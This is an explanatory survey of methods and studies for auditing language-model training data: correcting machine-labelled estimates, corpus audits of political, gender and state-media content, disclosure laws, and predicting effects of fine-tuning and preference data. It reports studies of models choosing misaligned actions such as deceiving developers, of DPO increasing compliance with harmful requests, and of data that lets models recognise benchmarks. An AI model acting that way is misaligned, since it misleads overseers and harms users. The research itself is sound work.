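The corrected lift of 2.1 is very uncertain. In a sample of 5,000 texts, human coders would find both concepts in only nine. If seven of those nine also had both tags, the interval for the lift would run from about 0.7 to 3.6, even before allowing for uncertainty in A and B. To narrow the interval, the auditor needs to include many more texts with both tags and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

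For regressions, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct each text's contribution to the equation that determines the coefficients. An auditor can then control for source or topic while correcting for tagging errors, as long as the human-coded sample covers the relevant texts.

People can't code a reference sample for each of hundreds of millions of pairs, so the correction has to come after the search and cover only the associations the auditor might report. It can remove false findings, but it will miss real associations that tagging errors hid from the search. If the auditor is already concerned about an association, such as one between nationality and crime, it therefore makes sense to draw a reference sample even if the tags don't show one.

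### A test of 21 remedies

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often errors in language models' labels change a study's conclusions. The study covered 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including stance in tweets, ideology in party manifestos and misinformation. The researchers used 18 models, with several reasonable prompts per task, to produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another, such as whether tweets containing "Trump" were more likely to present content moderation as a problem. A corpus audit tests the same kind of hypothesis when it compares texts with and without a concept.

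For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and another with the model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or found one in the opposite direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
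|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Even the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases. Larger models missed fewer real differences, but they found nearly as many false ones as the smallest did. Random labels rarely produced false differences, so the models' errors must often have been related to the groups being compared. Even when the direction of an effect was right, its estimated size was unreliable. GPT-4o's estimates were off by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them were within 10% of the human-labelled result.

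The usual signs of quality gave little protection against wrong conclusions. Some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93 had a risk of over 50% of producing one. Agreement between human coders was not significantly related to this risk, and the type of prompt made almost no difference. The risk was highest for results near the usual significance threshold, but it remained substantial for clearer results. Together, the factors Baumann and colleagues examined explained only about 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

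Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results makes wrong conclusions much more likely. For 94% of hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. An auditor who tries several taggers and reports the most striking association could unintentionally report one that is false or reversed.

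The 21 remedies combined three ways of choosing texts for human coding, three ways of using the human codes, and, where the analysis also used machine labels, three ways of choosing the model. How the human codes were used mattered most:

- **Replacing the machine labels only where human ones existed** left false differences at 30–38%, because nearly all the labels still came from the model.
- **Correcting the analysis**, with DSL or the method by Gligorić and colleagues, greatly reduced false differences. The latter brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human codes. But the share of real differences missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected combination.
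- **Using only the human codes** gave about 10% false differences with 100 codes. With 1,000 codes, the overall risk was about 20%, the best average result of any approach.

Human codes alone beat the corrected analyses, perhaps because a few hundred codes give only noisy estimates of the tagger's errors. Gligorić and colleagues designed their analysis to be at least as accurate as human codes alone, but that guarantee applies to large samples. Missed differences increase because a hundred human codes contain little information about a small difference, so a valid interval has to be wide. A corrected interval from 0.7 to 3.6 therefore doesn't show that there is no association.

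These results probably overstate the risk in some ways. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct and judged conclusions by statistical significance, so a small change in a borderline result could count as an error. A large audit is less likely to miss differences, because billions of texts give enough data to detect even a weakened association. But with that much data, almost any differential error will be statistically significant, so false differences are a bigger problem.

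### Results with newer models

The models in this test are now well behind the frontier, and the evidence from stronger models is narrower. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compared three frontier models' ratings of how exposed the same work tasks were to AI. Agreement between models was as low as 57%, and their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The choice of model changed one estimated effect by a factor of 2.4 and turned a significant negative county-level result into an insignificant positive one. Deciding how exposed a job is to AI takes more judgement than recognising a crime report, so the disagreement and its effect on results may be smaller for many audit concepts.

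*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers specify their analysis in advance and run it on the next eligible model to be released. In a test, seven combinations of settings had produced false results with an earlier model, but only one still did with the new model. An auditor could likewise recheck a finding with a tagger released after the search. This would catch errors specific to one model, but not a stereotype that both models had learned.

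### When the human codes are wrong

Every correction so far treats the human codes as correct. If coders make the same differential errors as the tagger, the correction leaves the false association in place. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 texts, of which two fallible coders labelled 10%. The true regression slope was 1. The estimated slopes were too low by 0.41 to 0.85 whether they came from the tags alone, one coder's labels, or DSL with the coders' combined vote, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Adding a second coder didn't fix the problem because both coders tended to be wrong about the same difficult texts.

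Human labels that give the right prevalence can still give the wrong association. In the simulation with moderate coder errors, DSL with the combined vote estimated prevalence to within about 0.1 percentage points on average, because the coders' false positives and misses roughly cancelled out across all texts. These errors did not cancel out within the groups that the regression compared, so the estimated association was wrong.

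Chew and Williams therefore add an expert who reviews some of the coded texts and makes a final decision. They correct the coders' labels using the expert's, then use the results to correct the tags:

*g*<sub>*i*</sub> + (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> / π<sub>*i*</sub>) × (*m*<sub>*i*</sub> − *g*<sub>*i*</sub>) + (*R*<sub>*i*</sub>*V*<sub>*i*</sub> / π<sub>*i*</sub>ρ<sub>*i*</sub>) × (*E*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*<sub>*i*</sub>)

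The first two parts are the same as in DSL, except that *m*<sub>*i*</sub> replaces the human code. The term *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is a prediction of the expert's code that also uses the coders' labels. In the last part, *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the expert reviewed the text, ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the expert reviews the text once people have coded it, and *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expert's code.

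This removed nearly all the bias, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. Using only the expert-reviewed texts was also valid but usually less precise.

The full method cut the typical error, compared with using those texts alone, by 17% in the simulation with the best coders, by 10% with moderate ones, and by almost nothing when both the coders and the tagger were poor. Chew and Williams found a similar pattern in about 116,000 Wikipedia comments coded for personal attacks, although they had to treat the judgement of a separate panel of crowd workers as the truth.

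The expert should mostly review texts on which the coders disagree, but also some on which they agree. Suppose two coders agree on 1,800 of 2,000 texts and the expert checks a random 90 of the 1,800. If the expert overturns three, about 60 of the agreed codes are probably wrong, and checking only disagreements would have missed them all. For settings like theirs, Chew and Williams suggest having people code 10% to 20% of the texts and an expert review 10% to 25% of those. A web corpus is too large for that, but an auditor could apply the same shares to a random subset. The method can't correct the expert's own biases, so they can still affect the results.

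Some texts may have no single right code. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* criticises correction methods for assuming that one always exists, and instead uses the same kind of correction to estimate the share of texts that are ambiguous. Several models code the corpus, and the auditor treats texts on which they disagree as ambiguous. People then judge which texts in a random sample are ambiguous. If the models disagree on 5% of the corpus and 6% of the sample, and people judge 8% of the sample ambiguous, the corrected share is 5% + (8% − 6%) = 7%. The auditor would then report prevalence as a range seven percentage points wide.

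### Choosing texts to check as results come in

Human codes are most useful where the tagger is likely to be wrong. Gligorić and colleagues prompt the model for its confidence in each label, use the human codes collected so far to learn how confidence relates to error, and send human coders more of the texts with high expected error. They then weight the coded texts to correct for the uneven selection. In studies of politeness, stance and media bias, this reduced the number of human codes needed by more than 25%. Baumann and colleagues found that how texts were chosen made only a minor difference, so the savings may not carry over to every task.

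Auditors may also want to check the results as they go and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow this, because each extra look is another chance for the interval to exclude the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for constructing intervals that have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the process, so an auditor can stop at any time. The method first selects texts at random until at least 30 have human codes. It then sends people more of the texts whose human code is hard to predict, while giving every text some chance of selection.

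On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, the method needed about 870 human codes to produce a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. The method estimates only an average, such as a prevalence. An auditor could apply it separately to texts with and without A and compare the two intervals, though each interval would need a higher confidence level.

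Adaptive checking works less well when the tagger has learned a stereotype, because the tagger may be confident about the very texts it gets wrong. Suppose people check only one in 1,000 of the texts that the tagger labels confidently. The estimate remains valid, but each mistake they find counts as 1,000, so a single human code can change the result sharply. When measuring an association between a group and a crime, the auditor should set a higher minimum checking rate for texts that mention the group, however confident the tagger is.

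## What audits of pretraining text have found

The first auditors of pretraining corpora counted words, searched for phrases and inspected sources. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a filtered crawl of the web, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2024) introduced a platform for searching and counting text in very large corpora. Several later audits measure associations, and some also test whether a model trained on the text has learned them.

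### Political leaning

Earlier studies found that large commercial chatbots tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined whether training text leans the same way. They drew random samples from four pretraining datasets, sampled the Olmo 3 SFT data, and used all of the Olmo 3 preference data. They left out most code, mathematics and non-English text. Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral also covering documents that had no political content.

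| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, later stage) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

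The sampling is good, and the 95% interval for Dolma 3's ratio is narrow (1.73 to 1.82), but it doesn't account for tagging errors. On news articles that people had coded, the two models found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratios are higher.

False positives could matter more, because about 94% of the Dolma 3 documents were labeled neutral. On a small set of web documents, the models identified 81% of left-leaning texts and 89% of right-leaning ones. If they do equally well on Dolma 3 but also mislabel 2% of neutral documents as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 1. If they instead mislabel 1% in each direction, the ratio would be about 2.6. The web set contained no neutral texts, so it can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

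Ceron and colleagues also matched documents to news outlets. Of those matched to a left- or right-leaning outlet, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) leaned left. They call this check classifier-free, but it counts only documents that the two models had already labelled left or right. The check is better evidence of the skew's direction than of its size.

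A second analysis measured support for eight policies, such as restricting migration. GPT-5.4 mini received a short definition of each policy, examples, and a rule that a related topic alone does not count. These instructions are closer to a codebook than the left–right prompt, which partly relies on which issues a document covers. When two people coded 200 documents for the same policies, kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 and was below 0.667 for five of the eight. Ceron and colleagues chose those documents for their similarity to policy statements, so GPT-5.4 mini's average precision of 78% on them may not hold for the whole corpus.

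The researchers then had models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, collecting 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight policies, the base Olmo 3 model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.99).

The correlation between Olmo 3's political stances and those in Dolma 3 doesn't show that the model got its stances from that corpus in particular, because the corpora are so alike. The stances in Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb have a correlation of 0.956. Given both correlations, Olmo 3's correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least 0.76, even though the model wasn't trained on RefinedWeb. A policy on which two corpora leaned in opposite directions would provide a better test, but there were none. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

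### Gender and occupation

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used the *What's In My Big Data?* platform to retrieve 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, an earlier version of the same corpus. A program then searched them for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word such as "he" or "she". Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

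Word matching is easy to repeat exactly, but it doesn't check whom a word refers to, so "The nurse told him to sit down" adds to the count of male nurses. The documents also came from a search tool, so they are a random sample only if the tool picked randomly among its results.

Thaler and colleagues generated over 3 million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". The gender shares in the base OLMo 7B model's responses correlated strongly with those in Dolma, though women's share was slightly lower in the responses. Women were mentioned more often in responses from fine-tuned versions, but the differences between occupations remained. A correlation across 220 occupations is more informative than one across eight policies, but it still can't show which text the model learned the pattern from.

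The newer Olmo 3 gave different results from OLMo 7B. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 write about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model made the worker female more often than expected from US labour statistics. They did not count gender in the pretraining text, and they prompted the base model with first-person descriptions, so either the text or the prompts could explain the difference.

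The study did examine the SFT data. After SFT, the odds of the model generating a female worker were 2.3 times as high as for the base model, enough to raise a 50% share to 70%. But female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the SFT data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations studied were male. An auditor relying on the occupation counts would have wrongly predicted a shift toward male workers.

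### State media

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched all 189 million Chinese documents in the web corpus CulturaX for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They compared these documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an official news app. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2).

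About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched, or 2 to 15 times the overall rate. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

The code here is an exact rule, so a program can apply it to every document without sampling. Human annotators who looked at matched pairs generally suspected copying. The rule misses paraphrases and would also match a page that quotes a scripted article to criticise it.

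Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so checking sources alone would have missed most of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) does rely on a list of state-controlled outlets, which lets it cover many more languages. It found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora, and they made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. If other websites copy state media as often in other languages as they do in Chinese, the amount of text that originated with governments could be much larger.

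Waight and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary CulturaX documents. They then gave every version the same English fine-tuning. Using GPT-4o, they compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the fine-tuning.

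All three sets of text made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said it was a democracy, while the model trained on ordinary web text still called it autocratic.

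The experiment's main strength is the comparison with similar news, which suggests that the scripting matters and not just the subject. The size of the effect is less certain because the model saw the Chinese documents at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, instead of mixed in with the other data.

### Text about AI systems

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted exact phrases that chatbots use about themselves, which doesn't require a codebook. "As an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma and not at all in the Pile, but 2,664 times per billion in a set of instruction data. The paper concludes that pretraining text mostly depicts machines that speak, while post-training data contains text in a machine's own voice. An auditor looking for the source of a chatbot's stock disclaimers should therefore start with the post-training data.

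Depictions of AI in pretraining text could affect how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of later-stage data. One model trained on the unchanged text, and another trained on the text with most material about AI removed. Two others trained with added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

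The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
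|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results show clearly that text about AI can change a model's choices, and the effect of the positive documents extended to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that negative depictions make models worse is weaker. Adding them had no effect on the textbook scenarios. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed over 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing negative depictions alone.

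All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. The model trained on negative documents also ended up better than the unchanged one, so an auditor who found those documents and predicted a worse final model would have been wrong. The reported error bars cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

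### How the corpus audits compare

The three audits that measured associations in pretraining text meet different parts of the content-analysis standard:

| | Ceron and colleagues | Thaler and colleagues | Waight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Short definitions, with examples for the eight policies | Word lists | An exact rule for overlapping text |
| Sample | Random documents | Search results for each occupation | Every document |
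| Human check | Yes, but not on a random sample of the corpora | Not part of the counting | Yes, on matched pairs |
| Correction for tagging errors | No | No | For ratings of some model answers |
| Model test | Models trained on the same datasets | Models trained on the same corpus | Additional pretraining of an existing model |

Waight and colleagues used design-based supervised learning to correct their comparisons of commercial models' answers in English and Chinese, and the results barely changed. Ceron and colleagues could correct their corpus figures in a similar way. For example, people could code 500 of the Dolma 3 documents labelled left, 500 labelled right and 2,000 labelled neutral, which would provide the missing false-positive rates.

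### Why it is hard to link pretraining text to behaviour

The most direct test is to change an association in the corpus, retrain the model and compare the results. This is fairly cheap for fine-tuning, because a few thousand examples can change a model noticeably. Pretraining costs more. Each run for *Alignment Pretraining*, which trained a small model, took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $40,000 at the rate of roughly $2 an hour implied by Ai2's cost estimate for Olmo 3. Repeating the pretraining stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $2.3 million, and researchers would need several runs of each version to separate a small effect from chance.

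Researchers can save money by changing only the last part of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the positive documents only in the final 10% of base-model training produced most of the benefit. Researchers can also use very small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes this for research on reducing bias, and finds that the small BabyLM corpus has roughly the same balance of topics as the text used to train BERT. However, BERT's corpus mentions Black people and Muslims much more than the BabyLM corpus does, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

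Removing a single association from a pretraining corpus would be hard even with unlimited money. An auditor can read a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples and rewrite every relevant one, but in a web corpus the same association can come from news, novels, forums and job advertisements. Deleting every sentence that contains both "nurse" and "she" would leave stories about nurses called Mary. Deleting all government and news domains from the Chinese part of CulturaX would leave 88% of the documents that match state-coordinated text.

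A retrained model may still show the association even if the deleted text contributed to it, because the remaining text is enough to produce it. If the association disappears, the deletion may have removed something else that mattered. Comparing models trained on different corpora avoids retraining, but the corpora must differ on the association in question, and those that Ceron and colleagues examined hardly did.

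### Access to training text

These audits were possible because the corpora are public. Most frontier developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to look for traces of the text in the models. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. This method can show that text is in a corpus, but not how common it is or what appears near it.

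Disclosure laws don't give auditors the data they need. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the two main ones. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve categories such as how they acquired the data and whether it includes copyrighted material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". OpenAI's Californian disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. A summary like this contains no documents for an auditor to sample and code, and no counts of what the training documents say.

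Developers object even to these requirements. xAI argues that the Californian law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. Orr argues that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why developers included them or how anyone could contest the decision, so more detailed summaries might not make companies more accountable.

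The case for mandates is that copyright holders, people whose private information is in the data, and researchers can't check whether a developer has respected their interests without knowing what data it used. Ceron and colleagues add that documentation lets people trace a model's behaviour to its data, but warn that the same knowledge could help someone manipulate a model's politics. Orr is right that the data's contents don't reveal motives, but the contents are what corpus auditors lack. Knowing why a developer used a website would not show them whether the site's articles associate a nationality with crime.

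Developers could allow audits without publishing their full corpora. A regulator could require them to give approved auditors a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. With 200,000 documents, auditors could measure a fivefold lift between concepts that each appear in 1% of documents. Alternatively, a developer could run an auditor's codebook on its own corpus and release only the counts. That would protect trade secrets better, but someone independent would still need to draw the sample and check the tags.

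## Predicting what fine-tuning and preference data will teach

An auditor can use fine-tuning data to predict that two concepts are associated, and also that a model will behave a certain way more often in response to a certain kind of prompt. Training on these data takes fairly little compute, so the auditor can then test the prediction.

### A stock phrase in answers to maths problems

The phrase "I hope it is correct" comes from the SFT data for Tulu 3, a model that Ai2 fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Jiang and colleagues labelled 10,000 of the examples with SAE features and looked for prompt features that occurred with particular response features. Prompt features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX correlated with response features for hope.

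When Jiang and colleagues read the examples behind those labels, they found answers to maths problems that contained the stock phrase. The model that wrote the answers had been told to use the phrase as part of a fixed format. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one. From the labels alone, a reader could have concluded that the answers were encouraging.

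Jiang and colleagues could not tell from the data which part of a prompt would trigger the phrase in Tulu 3, because the possible triggers tended to occur together. They listed five, including whether a problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. They then wrote new prompts that varied these features and recorded how often Tulu 3 used the phrase.

Maths questions and some coding questions triggered the phrase when they had several parts and a character. For example, a three-part programming exercise about a shopkeeper called Maria would be more likely to get the phrase than a single question about sorting a list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

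Removing the phrase from the data and retraining would be a stricter test, but it is hard to see where else Tulu 3 could have picked up such an odd habit. An auditor who had predicted the phrase only in maths answers would have missed it in answers to coding questions. Five yes-or-no features make 32 combinations, so testing for such misses with 20 prompts per combination would take only 640 responses.

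### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

With preference data, the auditor looks for features that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. An average over the whole dataset can be hard to interpret. For example, if chosen responses contain more refusals overall, DPO might make a model better at declining dangerous requests or make it refuse harmless requests for advice.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for differences within groups of similar pairs. They applied their method to the Dolci pairs, using an SAE for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data. One version of the method starts from the features of the responses:

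1. **Group the features.** The SAE has about 65,000 features. Those that tend to be active in the same texts go into one cluster, which gives 814 clusters.
2. **Group the pairs by topic.** For each pair, the method measures how active each cluster is in the two responses combined. It sorts pairs with similar results into 512 groups, after setting aside 12,993 pairs with very little activity.
3. **Score each pair.** A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a cluster is the average over the cluster's features.
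4. **Compare the groups.** For each group and cluster, the method subtracts the average score outside the group from the average inside it.
5. **Test the difference.** It calculates a Welch statistic, which compares two averages without assuming that scores vary equally in both, and an effect size.
6. **Check both halves of the data.** It repeats the comparison on even-numbered and odd-numbered pairs and keeps results that have the same sign in both.

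Step 2 ignores which response won because the test would otherwise be circular. Suppose 1,000 pairs about weapons each contain one refusal and one helpful answer. Annotators chose the refusal in 500 pairs and the helpful answer in the other 500, so they had no overall preference. Grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would separate the two sets of 500. One group would seem to show a strong preference for refusals and the other a strong preference against them. Grouping by topic keeps all 1,000 pairs together, and the average difference is zero.

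### A worked example

Suppose a cluster contains ten features related to refusing. In one pair, seven of them are active in the rejected response, and two of those seven are also active in the chosen one. The five active only in the rejected response count as −1 and the other five count as 0, so the pair's average score is −0.5.

Now suppose there are 100,000 pairs, of which 400 are in a group about dangerous requests. The average scores are:

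| | Inside the group | Outside the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Even-numbered pairs | −0.23 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| Odd-numbered pairs | −0.17 | 0.02 | −0.19 |

If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 inside the group and 0.2 outside, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4²/400 + 0.2²/99,600) ≈ 0.02

The difference is therefore about 11 standard errors from zero. Dividing it by the pooled standard deviation gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of about −1.1. The two halves agree, so the method keeps the result. By default it ranks results by the smaller of the two half-sample differences, which is 0.19 here. The auditor would predict that DPO will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often.

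Having the same sign in both halves is weak evidence by itself. If none of the 416,768 combinations of group and cluster had a real difference, about half would still pass. Ranking by the smaller of the two differences is better at moving chance results down the list, but it works less well for small groups. The smallest group in Dolci had 28 pairs. If its scores also had a standard deviation of 0.4, chance would produce a difference of at least 0.19 in the same direction in both halves about once in 350 tries. Across several hundred clusters, a group that small could easily produce one or two such results by chance.

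Comparing each group with the rest of the data also removes differences that are the same everywhere, such as those that arise because chosen responses are longer. A model can still learn these differences. For example, if chosen responses used more bold text by the same amount on every topic, the comparison would show no difference for any group. An auditor should therefore also look at the averages for the whole dataset.

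### Starting from the prompts

The other version of the method starts from prompt features. It selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly show a certain cluster of features, then tests whether the change from rejected to chosen responses differs from the change in other pairs. This version suits habits that appear only in a narrow context, such as the invented links and the praise for nonsense about physics.

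It also found patterns nobody would have thought to look for. Goodfire describes a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses describe the scene in detail, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. Bhalla and colleagues also found pairs that could help a model recognise which benchmark a question came from. That would make its results harder to trust.

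### How accurate the predictions were

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after training, used the SAE to measure how the features of its responses had changed, and compared these changes with the predicted ones.

The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9) in the version that starts from response features, and 58% (R² = 0.58) in the version that starts from prompts. Bhalla and colleagues expected the second figure to be lower because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data (roughly 260 pairs) and may have little effect on the model.

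An R² of 0.9 is high, but it measures how well the method predicts SAE features, not how well it predicts behaviour. The same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements. Suppose a feature named "refusal" actually activates on any apology. If chosen responses contain fewer apologies, the method will predict a fall in "refusal", and the SAE will measure one after training. The prediction will look accurate even if the model refuses as often as before.

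The test prompts also came from the dataset used for training, so the result is weak evidence of how the model responds to other prompts. A high R² can also depend on a few large changes. Suppose five of 100 clusters rise by 1, exactly as predicted. The method predicts no change in the other 95, but they drift up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.07. R² would be about 0.9, even though the method predicted none of the changes in those 95 clusters.

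These figures also don't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. DPO trains a model to favour chosen responses over rejected ones, so even a count of words in each might predict many of the changes. Goodfire argues that its approach is better than having a language model read the data, because the language model's prediction of what training will do is a guess. Comparing the two methods' predictions on the same dataset would test that claim.

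### Checking behaviour directly

Many chosen responses in Dolci comply with unsafe requests, which suggested that DPO would weaken the model's refusals. Bhalla and colleagues checked this with benchmarks that don't depend on the SAE, including HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound unsafe.

Models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. This happened with Llama-3.1-8B and two Olmo models trained on Dolci, and with Llama-3.1-70B trained on the Tulu 3 preference data. In one of Goodfire's examples, a user asked for help with a thriller in which a character had illegally converted a handgun to fully automatic fire. The model declined before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

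The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO. Training seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general, which is an improvement for harmless requests and a problem for dangerous ones. The audit's prediction about dangerous requests was correct, but a developer would need both results to decide what to do about the data.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested four of the narrower predictions: praise in response to physics nonsense, the strange fan fiction, recognising benchmarks, and links on sensitive topics. All four behaviours increased after DPO. For physics and fan fiction, they wrote new prompts based on the clusters and had GPT-5.5 rate the responses. For benchmarks, they checked whether the model named the right one, and for sensitive topics, they counted the links.

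These tests show that the method can find real problems in a dataset whose developers were trying to avoid them. But we can't tell from them how often its predictions are wrong, because Bhalla and colleagues chose to report some of the most interesting and egregious results. An auditor deciding how far to trust the ranking would want to know how many of, say, 50 randomly chosen predictions from the top 1,000 came true.

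Goodfire also tested the method on a problem it had planted. Bhalla and colleagues altered about 5% of the SFT examples and 5% of the preference pairs so that responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. Goodfire reports that its method identified the cause. But "goblin" is an easy word to notice, and 5% of Dolci is about 13,000 pairs, 50 times as many as in a typical prompt cluster. Planting a subtler habit in 260 pairs would better test whether the method can find rare problems.

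### Why the starting model matters

A comparison of chosen and rejected responses leaves out what the model would have written itself. Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones refuse a set of dangerous requests. If the model already refuses 95% of those requests, learning to imitate the chosen responses could make it refuse less, even though the comparison suggests that training will increase refusals.

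DPO on HH-Harmless, a set of preference pairs intended to make models less harmful, made the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 less safe than it was after SFT. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than the model's own answers. An auditor can anticipate this by having the model answer a sample of the prompts before training and coding its answers along with the two responses in each pair.

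Experiments on the same model and several others also tested predictions of how fine-tuning would change the relative importance of 265 values, such as goal orientation and intellectual property rights. Predictions based on the data were generally better than chance. However, many values rose or fell together, depending on whether the model refused more or less often. The direction of that change alone could explain most of the results, so a good overall score does not mean that a method can predict each value separately.

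The same experiments give some support to Goodfire's case for using a model's activations. Training on buggy code lowered some of a model's safety-related values, even though the prompts were ordinary programming requests. The model's activations predicted this moderately well, while text embeddings didn't help. For ordinary SFT data, though, the embeddings tended to work better.

### What annotators prefer and what a dataset can measure

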